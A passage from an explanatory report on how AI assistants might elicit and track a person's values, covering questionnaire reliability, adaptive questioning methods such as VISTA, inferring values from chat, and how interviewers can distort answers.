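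Even then, one or more of Maya's 19 scores may cross the line when her values have not changed. If the scores' errors were independent, the chance of this happening would be 62%. A surprising change in a single value is therefore a reason to ask her about it rather than to rewrite the profile automatically.

The threshold is also based on how much the average respondent's answers vary, and Maya's may vary much less. Since the questionnaire is short, she could fill it in three times over a few weeks, and the analyst could see how much her own scores vary. This ordinary variation is also the baseline for judging whether an AI interviewer has changed someone's answers.

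### Kelly's case for change

Kelly thought of people as "a form of motion", so, as Yorke explains, nobody should expect the same person to produce nearly identical grids on two occasions. A method that gave the same result before and after an important event in Maya's life would have missed something. Bannister and Mair, who developed Kelly's ideas, therefore wanted to judge a method by whether it shows stability and change where a researcher would predict them.

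The interview can cause change too. Some of Yorke's teachers said the grid made them think in new ways about their work, and another researcher, Reid, remarked that grids are as likely to change people's outlook as to measure changes in it. Maya's second grid may differ from her first partly because completing the first one made her think.

The psychometric reply is that noise also produces different answers. A method that returned random numbers would register a change every time. Evidence that a method detects real change must show that its results stay steady when nothing has changed and differ when something has. Researchers can therefore defend low reliability as a sign of real change only after measuring the error separately.

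The usual way to separate measurement error from real change is to retest people before their values have had much time to change. If all the instability behind the one-month correlation of 0.90 is error, the two-year correlation of 0.60 implies that people's true values correlate at about 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, over two years. Most of the extra instability over the longer period would then be real change. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from quite different samples, and people who remember their answers after a month will seem steadier than they are.

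The time between tests also affects how much Maya's scores must change before the change counts as real. With the same standard deviation of 0.8, that threshold is 0.7 points if the retest correlation is 0.90 and 1.4 points if it is 0.60. An analyst who used the lower, two-year correlation would count other people's real changes as error and so miss real changes in Maya.

### Signs that a change is real

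Bardi and colleagues give the best evidence that shifts in questionnaire scores aren't all noise. In four studies, they tested whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle change together. Among their 811 pupils, when one value became more important, similar values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. The pattern of these changes nearly matched Schwartz's circle. If each score had changed at random, this pattern would not have appeared.

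Centring explains part of the opposition, because a rise in one centred score has to come with a fall somewhere else. But it doesn't explain why the falls were mostly on the opposite side of the circle. The pattern held less well over a shorter period. Among 119 British students retested after three months, stimulation tended to fall when hedonism rose, even though the two are next to each other on the circle.

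An orderly change can still be temporary. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which security values became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. Similarly, if burglars broke into Maya's flat, she might rate security highly for months. Her ratings would be accurate at the time, but an assistant that overwrote her profile the next day would be treating a temporary change as a lasting one. Retesting her again some months later would help show whether the change had lasted.

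Neighbouring values can help detect smaller changes. Suppose Maya's scores for both kinds of self-direction and for stimulation each fall by 0.8. None of these falls passes the threshold of 1.2 on its own, but the average of the three scores has less error. If the errors are independent, the threshold for the average is 1.2 / √3, or about 0.7, so a fall of 0.8 passes it. The errors may not be independent, since one tiring day could make her feel less adventurous in every answer.

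Life events also help in judging whether a shift in scores is real. Bardi and colleagues found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and that age made little difference once they took events into account. A shift in Maya's scores is therefore easier to believe after she changes jobs than after an uneventful spring.

Asking Maya whether her values have changed can't settle whether they have. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2021) reports four studies in which 934 participants rated their past, present and future values. People generally saw their values as changing. Bardi and colleagues had found that when values change, opposed values move in opposite directions, but younger participants didn't see this pattern in their own values. The paper also cites a study in which people reported more change over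 the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. Maya may therefore sincerely say that a priority is permanent when it isn't.

It is more useful to ask why a particular answer changed. Yorke describes a year-long study of a therapy group in which the relationships between patients' constructs stayed much the same while their views of one another changed markedly. Maya's view of a job could also change while her values stay the same. If the cooperative's rating for pride rises from 2 to 6, she may have changed her mind about what makes work worth doing, or she may have read that the city has finally agreed to build the cycle routes. In the second case, the assistant only needs to update what it has recorded about the job.

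## Deciding how much to ask

Maya has now rated 57 portraits, compared six jobs, completed a laddering interview and repeated part of it two months later. Few people would do all that to get better help with a loan or a flat. Anyone building a value profile therefore has to decide which questions are worth the respondent's time, and whether an assistant could learn some answers without asking.

### Minutes, judgements and disclosure

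| Method | Usual time | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) | 4 to 8 minutes | Make 57 ratings |
| Repertory grid, ten elements by ten constructs | 45 to 60 minutes | Think of ten distinctions and their opposites, then make 100 ratings |
| Laddering interview | 60 to 75 minutes | Build five to ten ladders, with perhaps 15 to 30 open answers |

The time for the grid is an average from *A Manual for the Repertory Grid*. Torres and colleagues report the laddering figures, which come from Reynolds and Gutman. The count of open answers assumes three "why" questions per ladder, as in Maya's first ladder.

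The questionnaire takes by far the least time, at four to eight seconds per portrait. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes even shorter options for researchers, 10- and 20-item versions of an older 40-item questionnaire. They were developed with data from 38,049 people and checked on another 29,143. The short versions reproduce the correlations found with the long one, which is what most researchers need. But Maya needs an accurate score for herself, and saving a few minutes isn't worth the risk that, with ten items for ten values, one misread portrait would decide her whole score for a value.

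Grids grow quickly because every new construct needs a rating for every element. Going from ten of each to fifteen raises the number of ratings from 100 to 225. The George Kelly Society reports that the amount of new information starts to level off at around 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of elements, which could mean 400 ratings. That may be reasonable in a course of therapy, but even 100 ratings is a lot for an assistant to ask for.

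Laddering requires the fewest answers, but each takes more thought. Maya only has to recognise herself in a portrait, whereas in laddering she has to find a reason and put it into words. Forms that respondents fill in alone mainly save the interviewer's time.

Laddering also reveals the most about a person's life. Whoever holds the record learns very little about Maya's life from a rating of 5 for dependability, but learns from her two short ladders that she has an eight-year-old daughter and what time she likes to be home. An assistant needs some of this information to give good advice, but the interviewer should tell her before starting what will be stored.

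### Answering with less care

People may answer with less care as a task drags on, settling for answers that are good enough. Survey researchers call this satisficing. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a reason to ask fewer questions, citing work by Barge and Gehlbach.

Even a few careless answers can distort a profile considerably. Suppose Maya had grown tired near the end of the questionnaire and marked 4 instead of 5 on her last portrait for self-direction in action, and 4 instead of 2 on her last one for power over resources. Her means would have been 5.00 and 3.00 instead of 5.33 and 2.33. This would have reduced the gap between the two values by a third, and nothing in the profile would have looked wrong.

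In a repertory grid, fatigue affects the constructs a respondent gives. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* warns that respondents become "saturated" and may start to give superficial answers. In a laddering interview, a tired respondent may agree with whatever word the interviewer offers. Repeating the method won't necessarily reveal these problems, because someone who marks 4 whenever she is bored may give the same answers each time.

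Asking more questions can make a profile worse. It helps to ask the important ones first and spread the rest over several days, but the interviewer still has to know which ones are important.

### Picking the question that tells most

Adaptive questioning chooses each question in the light of the answers so far:

1. Start with a probability for each profile the person might have.
2. For every question not yet asked, work out how likely each answer is and how it would change those probabilities.
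3. Ask the question that should reduce the uncertainty most, on average over its possible answers.
4. Update the probabilities with the actual answer, and repeat until even the best remaining question would tell little.

Suppose an assistant considers only two profiles for Maya, "family first" and "career first", and thinks them equally likely. It could ask whether she keeps her evenings free. It expects a yes from 90% of family-first people and 30% of career-first people, so the chance of a yes is 60%. A yes would raise the probability of "family first" to 75% (0.45 / 0.60), and a no would lower it to 12.5% (0.05 / 0.40).

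The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For two profiles, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Here it would fall to 0.81 after a yes and 0.54 after a no, for an average of 0.70 (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54). The expected gain is therefore 0.30 bits. Asking whether she likes to do her job well would gain nothing if 90% of each group would say yes.

If Maya says yes and the assistant has more questions that separate the profiles equally well, each is worth less than the one before:

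| Answers so far | Probability of "family first" | Expected gain from the next question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.30 bits |
| One yes | 75% | 0.24 bits |
| Two yeses | 90% | 0.12 bits |

An assistant that stops when the gain falls below half its first value, or 0.15 bits, would ask two questions.

The calculation depends on what the assistant is trying to find out. By asking whether Maya goes to church, it might learn a great deal about her general profile but nothing about which job she would prefer. So it is better to score a question by what it reveals about the answers the assistant still needs.

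*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also counts the burden of asking. It defines a question's value as how well the assistant can expect to do with the answer, minus how well it can expect to do without it, minus that burden. If no answer could change what the assistant believes or does, the question isn't worth asking. For example, when both flats on Maya's list allow pets, the assistant can skip asking her about pets.

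### Eight questions out of 131

Xu and colleagues built a system that does this with real survey answers. They used the answers of 5,652 people in the United States and Britain to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, trust, science and other subjects. Each person had answered about 130 of 226 questions. The researchers turned nearly all the questions into a choice between two opposite statements, so answers on longer scales no longer showed degree.

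VISTA first learns from 3,956 of these people how answers tend to go together, which lets it summarise anyone's answers as 32 numbers, each with a range of uncertainty. To choose a question, it draws 64 possible versions of the person from those ranges, estimates how each would answer, and picks the question that should reveal most about the answers it has to predict. It recalculates the 32 numbers after each reply and stops when the best remaining question's score is below a set fraction of the first question's score.

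VISTA predicted eight answers for each of 848 people it hadn't seen before. It asked an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions (6%) before stopping, and achieved 93.5% of the gain from using all of a person's answers. One question achieved 43.5% of that gain, and two achieved 70.1%. Asking ten questions, the most the researchers tried, made no clear difference compared with stopping earlier.

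They compared it with computerised adaptive testing, the standard method for adaptive questionnaires. Adaptive testing stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2% of the gain, and its best setting reached 42.2%. But the version they tested places everyone on a single scale, which suits an exam better than a survey about religion, immigration and science, so it wasn't a very strong baseline.

The 94% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. VISTA beat the best version of the standard test by 51 percentage points in its share of the gain, but by only 1.65 points in accuracy. If both shares refer to the same gain, knowing a person's full set of answers raised accuracy by only about three points in this test (1.65 / 0.51 ≈ 3.2). In another analysis of the survey, which didn't use a language model, knowing all of someone's answers raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%, and from 58.7% to 71.1% on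 questions that divide people. Although eight questions did nearly as well as 131, much about a person remained unpredictable even with the larger set.

VISTA can ask so few questions because it has learned from other people which answers tend to go together. If people who call religion important usually also want less immigration, it can infer one answer from the other. This saves questions with a typical respondent but risks misjudging an unusual one. Maya wants money mainly for the independence it would bring her. If most people who want money also want status, the system would infer that she does too, and it might stop before any question could correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how well a person's answers fit the learned pattern and asking more questions where the fit is poor, but they haven't tried it.

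The savings were smaller elsewhere. On PrimeX, a set of 48 questions about medicine, science, risk and basic beliefs about the world, VISTA asked a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain, about the same as the standard test. With simulated people choosing food, the standard test stopped after 10 comparisons, with little loss, while VISTA took 14.7. The real respondents had completed their surveys beforehand, so the results don't show whether people answer eight questions more carefully than 131.

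VISTA uses a small second network to turn the 32 numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers, instead of describing the person to the language model in words. The network adds this vector to the activity inside the model at one layer while the model processes text. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stays unchanged, and only the direction of the vector differs from user to user. When the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one, the network produces 16 artificial tokens and places them at the start of the prompt. On the World Values Survey, steering the model predicted people's choices 2.6 points better than putting all their answers in the prompt, though the two methods were about equal on the questions that divide people. Predicting survey answers doesn't establish that such a profile makes an assistant more useful.

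The main direction of the steering ran towards religious traditionalism, and the steered model's position for each new person correlated at 0.73 with that person's real position. So the researchers can partly interpret the vectors, but Maya couldn't read her 32 numbers and tell which was wrong. An assistant that used this method should at least keep her eight answers, which she can check.

### Choosing questions in an open interview

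Unlike a survey, which has fixed questions and answers, a laddering interview lets the interviewer make up the next question on the spot and lets Maya say anything in reply. Language models can write such questions. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed generative active task elicitation, in which a model asks a user open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about tricky cases, and uses the answers to predict what the user wants. The model chooses its questions without calculating how much each one is likely to reveal.

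Newer methods add the calculation. In BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, the possible profiles are written descriptions. When Xu and colleagues ran it for comparison, they had a language model invent 1,500 survey respondents. Each real answer made some of these imaginary people more likely to match the person answering and others less likely, and the system then asked the question it expected to best tell the remaining ones apart. This approach doesn't need thousands of real respondents, but the result depends on what sort of people a language model invents.

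*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also describes its candidates in words. Its prompts give the model several lists of preferences, each with a probability, and ask for the question that would best reveal what the user prefers. Maya could read these lists and cross out a wrong one, which she couldn't do with VISTA's numbers.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) scores each question by how much the answer would reveal about a hidden structure that links all of a person's preferences, because the question the system is least certain about isn't always the best one to ask. For example, the system may have no idea whether Maya prefers window seats, but it would learn little else from the answer. Scoring questions this way helps with a new user, as long as the links learned from other people hold for that user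 too.

*GUIDE* (2026) can choose between different kinds of question. A language model helps write the candidates, and the system scores each by how much it should reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the options. The system also stores conditional preferences separately, because a simple weight can't express them. Maya needs something like this because her rule that working late is fine on agreed nights but being on call every evening is not doesn't fit on a scale from "dislikes late work" to "likes it".

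All four methods still start from a list of possible profiles, preferences or options to rank. Expected gain is an average over the answers the system can foresee, so a question's score leaves out any answer that nobody foresaw. Before Maya's interview, no list of profiles would have contained "If I say I'll be home, I'm home." Asking why produced that entry, the most useful in her record, but a system that hadn't listed it as a possibility could have scored the question as nearly worthless.

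Much of the problem remains unsolved. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies which information language models choose to seek, but its simulation leaves out the parts that make an interview open: writing questions, answering in free text and having an unlimited range of things to find out.

For now, a mixture seems best. An interviewer can use calculated questions to find subjects where Maya's priorities are still unclear and affect a coming decision, then start a ladder on two or three of them by asking her why. Her answers have to guide the questions that follow. A rough rule is to stop when no plausible answer would change the assistant's advice. It is also worth ending with a question such as "What have I not asked about?", since no calculation would choose it.

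### Asking nothing

An assistant could skip the questions and infer a user's values from ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people, mostly students and young professionals, whom they recruited through their own networks. Over about a month, the participants chatted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. On average, participants had 8.5 sessions over 24 days, sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

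They also completed the PVQ-RR, and a language model answered the same 57 items for them, based on the chats. The model gave exactly the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Across the 19 values, its scores had a moderate rank correlation with people's own, about 0.58. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

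Coming within one point on a six-point scale is easier than it sounds. Two random ratings would be that close 44% of the time, and guessing the same sensible number every time can do much better. Of Maya's 15 ratings in the earlier table, 12 are a 3, 4 or 5, so an assistant that knew nothing about her and always answered 4 would be within one point on 80% of them.

The study's figures show the same problem. For self-direction in thought, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but agreement was almost no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 even with partial credit for near misses. For humility, the same kappa was 0.48, although only 58.7% of the ratings were within one point. The rank correlation is more informative than the percentage, but part of it may also come from priorities that most people share.

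Yun and colleagues showed each participant two unlabelled charts, one from the participant's own questionnaire and one from the model's answers. Of the 20 participants, 15 said their own chart represented them better. Some of the other five had good reasons to prefer the model's. One had misread several questions, and another thought she had stuck too close to the middle of the scale. A questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a model.

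The worst mistakes were about subjects that had never come up. One PhD student rated the security and stability of his country 5. The model gave it a 2, with an explanation written in his voice that this was "not really something I think about". He had just never mentioned it to Day. When he read the explanation, he began to doubt his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have led him to give up a value he holds. Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of trusting a machine too readily.

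The model also made too much of small details. It gave another participant a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, though he rated it 5 himself, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. A third participant rated caring for nature 6 and expected the model to infer this from his talk of meditation, but it gave him a 2. Sometimes the model did infer a value correctly from indirect evidence. It gave a 5 for national security to a participant who had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school, but never about national security itself.

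A system can avoid assuming that a person doesn't care about a value they haven't mentioned by leaving its score blank. *Value Faces* (2026) has models rate values in a conversation from 1 to 5, but enter "No data" when they find no evidence for or against a value. They also rate the strength of the evidence, which distinguishes someone who rejects tradition from someone who hasn't mentioned it. Across 12 models and 245 conversations, pairs of models differed by 0.84 points on average in their ratings. The models were moderately consistent with each other, but they could all still be wrong about the person.

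Inferring values from chat can also burden the user. The conversations take Maya no extra time if she would have had them anyway, but otherwise 3.3 hours of chat is at least 25 times as long as the questionnaire takes. Chat also exposes more personal information than the questionnaire does. In the study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to build value profiles. Participants also talked to Day about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, though neither the mother nor the roommate had agreed to this.

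### Values in interviews, blogs and life stories

Longer and more serious conversations might give a model better material. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts read the translated transcripts and named the most prominent of Schwartz's values in each. A majority vote then decided the top three of the ten broad values.

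The experts agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.389. On average, an expert's top three shared about 1.7 values with the top three of the others, where random picks would share 0.9. Qwen3, the best of four language models, also scored about 1.7. It was much worse than the experts at ordering the three, scoring 37 on a ranking measure to their 52. Combining three models by vote scored about ten points higher on both measures than the average single model.

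Two hours of talk therefore didn't settle which three values mattered most to a person, even for trained readers. The models could match the experts' picks, but nobody had asked the interviewees whether the experts were right. All four models also named security far more often than the experts did. An assistant that did the same would give many users overly cautious advice.

In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model break 791 blogs into short statements of what the writer believes or cares about. A second model judged whether each statement supported or opposed a value, and averaging these judgments gave the writer's score for that value. If a statement had nothing to do with a value, the method left that value unmeasured.

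In 86.6% of cases, a single statement pointed the same way as the writer's overall score. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but each overall score is an average of the same statements, so some agreement was inevitable. Their results correlated very weakly with an older method that counts value-related words, at 0.04 to 0.09 for matching groups of values. They argue convincingly that counting words misses context. For example, one blogger picked up some money, and the older method counted "money" as a sign of valuing power. But a weak match with a poor method can't show that the new one is good, and this test didn't compare the scores with the bloggers' own accounts of their values.

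Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) did make that comparison for the word-counting method in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*. Participants described a positive experience and a great challenge from their own lives and filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. The values in their stories correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.07 on average in one group and 0.12 in another. When people made up stories about ambiguous material instead, the average correlation was 0.01.

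The kind of text matters as well as the method. The life stories overstated achievement, probably because stories about challenges tend to be about success. In earlier work with the same dictionary, correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook posts and from 0.12 to 0.31 for essays in which people described their values. Newer language models interpret text far better than word counts do, but they can't find a value that the text doesn't express. A single direct request, such as "Write a few lines about what matters to you", may give a model more information about a person's values than weeks of small talk.

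Inference is probably most useful for deciding what to ask. From Maya's everyday chats, an assistant might have good evidence that she values careful work, a doubtful guess about money and nothing about her brother. It could then skip asking about careful work, check its guess about money and ask an open question about her brother. It should let her answer before it shows her its own guess. The PhD student had already put down a 5 when he read why it should be a 2. If he had read the explanation first, he might never have recorded the 5.

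## How an interviewer changes the answers

An interviewer can distort Maya's answers only if she already has views for them to misrepresent, and psychologists disagree about how many views people have before they are asked. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, raised the question in the title of a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" On one view, people already know what they want on most subjects, so an interviewer only has to ask clearly. On the opposing view, people hold a few basic values and have to work out what these imply whenever a question is unfamiliar, so the questioning helps shape the answer.

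### Reported and constructed answers

Value questionnaires assume that people can report their own values. Bardi and Goodwin defend this assumption in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, arguing that people know their values even if those values often guide behaviour unnoticed. The retest correlations of about 0.90 over a month support this view, since people who made up their ratings each time would be less consistent.

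The best-known evidence that people construct their answers comes from gambling, which Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

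Both bets gain nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. So did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

Slovic attributes preference reversals to the way naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of cash. Economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it. The reversals disappeared only in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent.

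Maya's answers could reverse in the same way. "Which job would you take?" and "How much would the logistics company have to pay you?" are about the same trade-off, but she may give salary more weight when she has to name a sum.

However, few people have a settled opinion about an 11-in-12 chance of winning chips, whereas most have thought about their families. The claim in *Poorly Thought-Out Values* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2019) is about complex and unfamiliar issues. Maya can probably report that her daughter matters more to her than her salary, but she probably has to construct an answer when asked how many evening calls she would accept for a 10% raise.

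When respondents construct their answers during the interview, it helps to ask in two ways and show them any conflicts. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public expressed their values on energy policy both informally and through a formal procedure. The two sets of values conflicted substantially, but the participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so.

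### Distortion and helpful reflection

An interviewer's influence distorts Maya's answer if she would have endorsed something else in the same interview without that influence. When the interviewer suggests "freedom" to her, for example, the comparison is an interview in which she hears only the "why" question. If she would then have talked about her daughter, "freedom" is a distortion, whether she would have remembered that answer or constructed it on the spot. This definition works even if people construct their answers and Maya would have endorsed nothing in particular without any questions.

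Helping someone reflect also changes their answers. When the interviewer asked what else affected dinner with her daughter, Maya remembered the ninety-minute commute to the cooperative, which may have made her like the job less. But she would want to take the commute into account no matter who reminded her of it.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether Maya still endorses an entry once she knows what prompted it. She probably wouldn't drop the commute because a question reminded her of it, but she might well drop "freedom" if she learned that the interviewer had suggested the word. It also helps to have a different interviewer check the entry some days later. Neither check is conclusive, because the first interviewer's influence can last. Nobody can interview Maya twice from the same starting point, so the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different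 treatments.

### Looking for reasons

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. If so, people should have few reasons ready to support them, and having to look for some should unsettle their ratings. Three experiments tested this:

1. Analysing their reasons for particular values led people to change how they rated those values.
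2. The change occurred only when the researchers had not given people supporting reasons.
3. The effect appeared across a range of individual differences. Among high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to the company they are in, the new ratings also predicted relevant attitudes less well than the ratings from before the analysis.

The second experiment shows that thinking about a value shifts its rating only when people have few reasons for it. In the third, high self-monitors' original ratings predicted their attitudes better than the ratings they gave after analysing their reasons. For everyone else, analysing reasons changed the ratings without making them less predictive, so the change wasn't necessarily a distortion.

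In 2003 Bernard, Maio and Olson extended this research to other kinds of values. In related work from that year, which Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe in *Attitudes and Values*, people read and rated reasons for and against equality. Their ratings of equality then fell less when they read an essay attacking it.

These findings matter for laddering because the interviewer asks for a reason at every step. If Maya has never wondered why loyalty matters, she may give whatever reason comes to mind and then adjust how highly she rates loyalty to fit it. The interviewer should collect her ratings before starting the ladders, keep both the ratings and the ladders, and ask her about any mismatch. Giving her supporting reasons might steady her ratings, as it did in the second experiment, but the ratings would then partly reflect the interviewer's thinking.

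Bardi and Goodwin expect most changes of this sort to fade, because people go back to not thinking about their values. But a value profile can preserve a change after it has faded in Maya. Bardi and Goodwin also describe two ways a change can last. Someone may repeatedly challenge the value in the same direction, or a single discussion may lead a person to connect the value with many situations in her life. A good laddering interview is close to that kind of discussion.

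Thinking about their reasons for a value can also bring people's behaviour closer to it. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (2001) found that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality treated two artificial groups more equally than people who had only been reminded of it. A second experiment found a similar effect for helpfulness.

The example people think about also matters. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) found that people shared points more equally after considering a typical example of equality than after an atypical one. If an interviewer explores Maya's loyalty only through her brother's loan, the loan may affect what loyalty means to her afterwards. It is safer to let her choose the example.

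### Patients and their therapists

A therapist has much longer than an interviewer to influence someone's values. In a study published in 1955, the psychologist David Rosenthal measured the moral values of 12 patients before and after treatment. The patients rated as most improved tended to have moved towards their therapists' values. Larry Beutler and his colleagues later studied the same convergence and came to see therapy as partly a process of persuasion.

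In a 1990 review, Timothy Kelly found that patients' values often moved towards their therapists', and that patients whose values converged were rated as more improved mainly when the therapists did the rating. This link is hard to interpret because therapists may see patients who have come to agree with them as healthier. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, associates good outcomes with patients and therapists having similar but not identical values.

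The samples were mostly small, and researchers disagreed about which values to measure and how to calculate convergence. Some of the movement may not come from therapists. Suppose a patient starts therapy during a terrible week and rates achievement 1 out of 6, while his therapist rates it 4. By the end of therapy he rates it 3. He has moved towards his therapist, but also towards almost everyone else. A fairer test is whether patients move more towards their own therapist's values than towards those of other therapists at the same clinic.

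This evidence is too weak to show how much an interviewer would shift Maya's values in an hour. It is more relevant to someone who talks with her about her life every week for years.

### Defending answers they never gave

People can fail to notice that an answer isn't theirs, which psychologists call choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, demonstrated it with a trick questionnaire and 160 people they met in a park:

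1. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One said that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
2. When the person turned the page, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard. Underneath were the same statements with their meaning reversed, so "forbidden" had become "permitted".
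3. The experimenter asked the person to read out and explain three ratings, two of them now attached to reversed statements. After each statement, the experimenter summed up the person's view in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?"

People noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better than others at noticing reversals.

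People's views can also shift toward answers they never gave. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people mark their agreement with political statements on a line from 0 to 100. The software moved some marks to the other side of the midpoint. Minutes later, people rated the statements again. Compared with ratings of the other statements, ratings of those with moved marks had shifted about 13 points further from people's original views, toward the false answers. After a week, the difference was about 5 points.

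Half of the participants also had to explain their answers. When they accepted a false answer, their later ratings shifted about 10 points further than the ratings of people who had accepted one and only confirmed it. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated the result. But this comparison leaves out everyone who noticed the change, and explaining made no significant difference across all the altered answers in the first experiment. The evidence that false answers shift attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that explaining them adds to the shift.

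Altering people's answers doesn't always affect their other decisions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although earlier work in Sweden had found one. They also found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't object to them. An interviewer who asks "How sure are you?" may therefore notice a mistake they would miss by asking "Is that right?"

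In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written replies and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to report 91% of these swaps. They had little reason to care about the texts and couldn't see the two side by side, so the result probably reflects hasty judgments more than values.

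Maya's agreement with a summary is weak evidence that it is correct. Suppose an interviewer's summaries are right 80% of the time, and Maya accepts 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 summaries, she accepts 76 that are right and 10 that are wrong, so her agreement raises the chance that a summary is right from 80% to only 88%. Her disagreement is more informative. She rejects 4 right summaries and 10 wrong ones, so it lowers that chance to 29%.

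The figure of one half comes from complete reversals that people read beside their own ratings, which gave them good reason to trust the page. They might question a spoken summary more readily. But an error such as replacing "dinner with my daughter" with "freedom" is subtler than a reversal and may be easier to miss.

A better check is to ask Maya to sum up the point herself before she sees the interviewer's version. The interviewer can then show her that version beside her exact words and ask what is wrong or missing. Maya should answer before she explains the interviewer's summary, because explaining it might persuade her that it is right.

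### Leading probes and the wish for approval

Survey researchers have long tried to keep interviewers from shaping answers. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, list the usual rules: read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one. A laddering interviewer can't follow a complete script, because each question depends on the previous answer, but can still avoid leading probes:

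| Maya has just said | Leading probe | Neutral probe |
|---|---|---|
| "I want my evenings free." | "Is it about your freedom?" | "Why do free evenings matter to you?" |
| "She can count on me." | "So family comes before work?" | "What do you mean by 'count on me'?" |
| "I don't know." | "Is it the money, perhaps?" | "When did it last come up?" |

An interviewer can influence the answers even with neutral wording. If Maya mentions her daughter and her father, and the interviewer asks only about her daughter, the record will contain more about her daughter. The interviewer should ask about both or let Maya decide which to discuss. If the interviewer says "That's lovely!" after one answer, Maya may also learn which answers are welcome.

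Respondents may slant their answers to win approval even when the interviewer does nothing wrong. This tendency, called social desirability bias, is especially hard to avoid with values because, as *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions* points out, values are themselves goals that people consider socially desirable. People who try hard to make a good impression tend to favour values that serve social harmony, such as benevolence and conformity, more than personally focused ones, such as achievement. Maya may therefore find it easier to tell an interviewer that she wants to be dependable than that she wants to be rich.

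Removing the interviewer seems to make some answers less flattering. Between two rounds of the European Social Survey, eight countries switched from face-to-face interviews to web and paper forms, while 20 kept their interviewers. Lugtig (2024), in *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10*, compared answers to 108 questions. Average answers moved by 0.04 standard deviations in the countries that kept interviewers and by 0.11 in those that switched. In the countries that switched, average trust in other people fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people described themselves as less happy and less religious.

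These figures may overstate how much an interviewer changes any one person's answers, because the people who agree to fill in a form may differ from those who agree to let an interviewer in. Lugtig could not tell from these data how much of the difference came from the interviewer and how much from who took part. Even if the average shift is smaller, the shift could be large for someone who cares a great deal about approval.

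### How much interviewers differ

If interviewers influence answers in different ways, people who share an interviewer will give slightly more similar answers than people who don't. The intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in answers that goes with who asked the questions. If each interviewer questions m people, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

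design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

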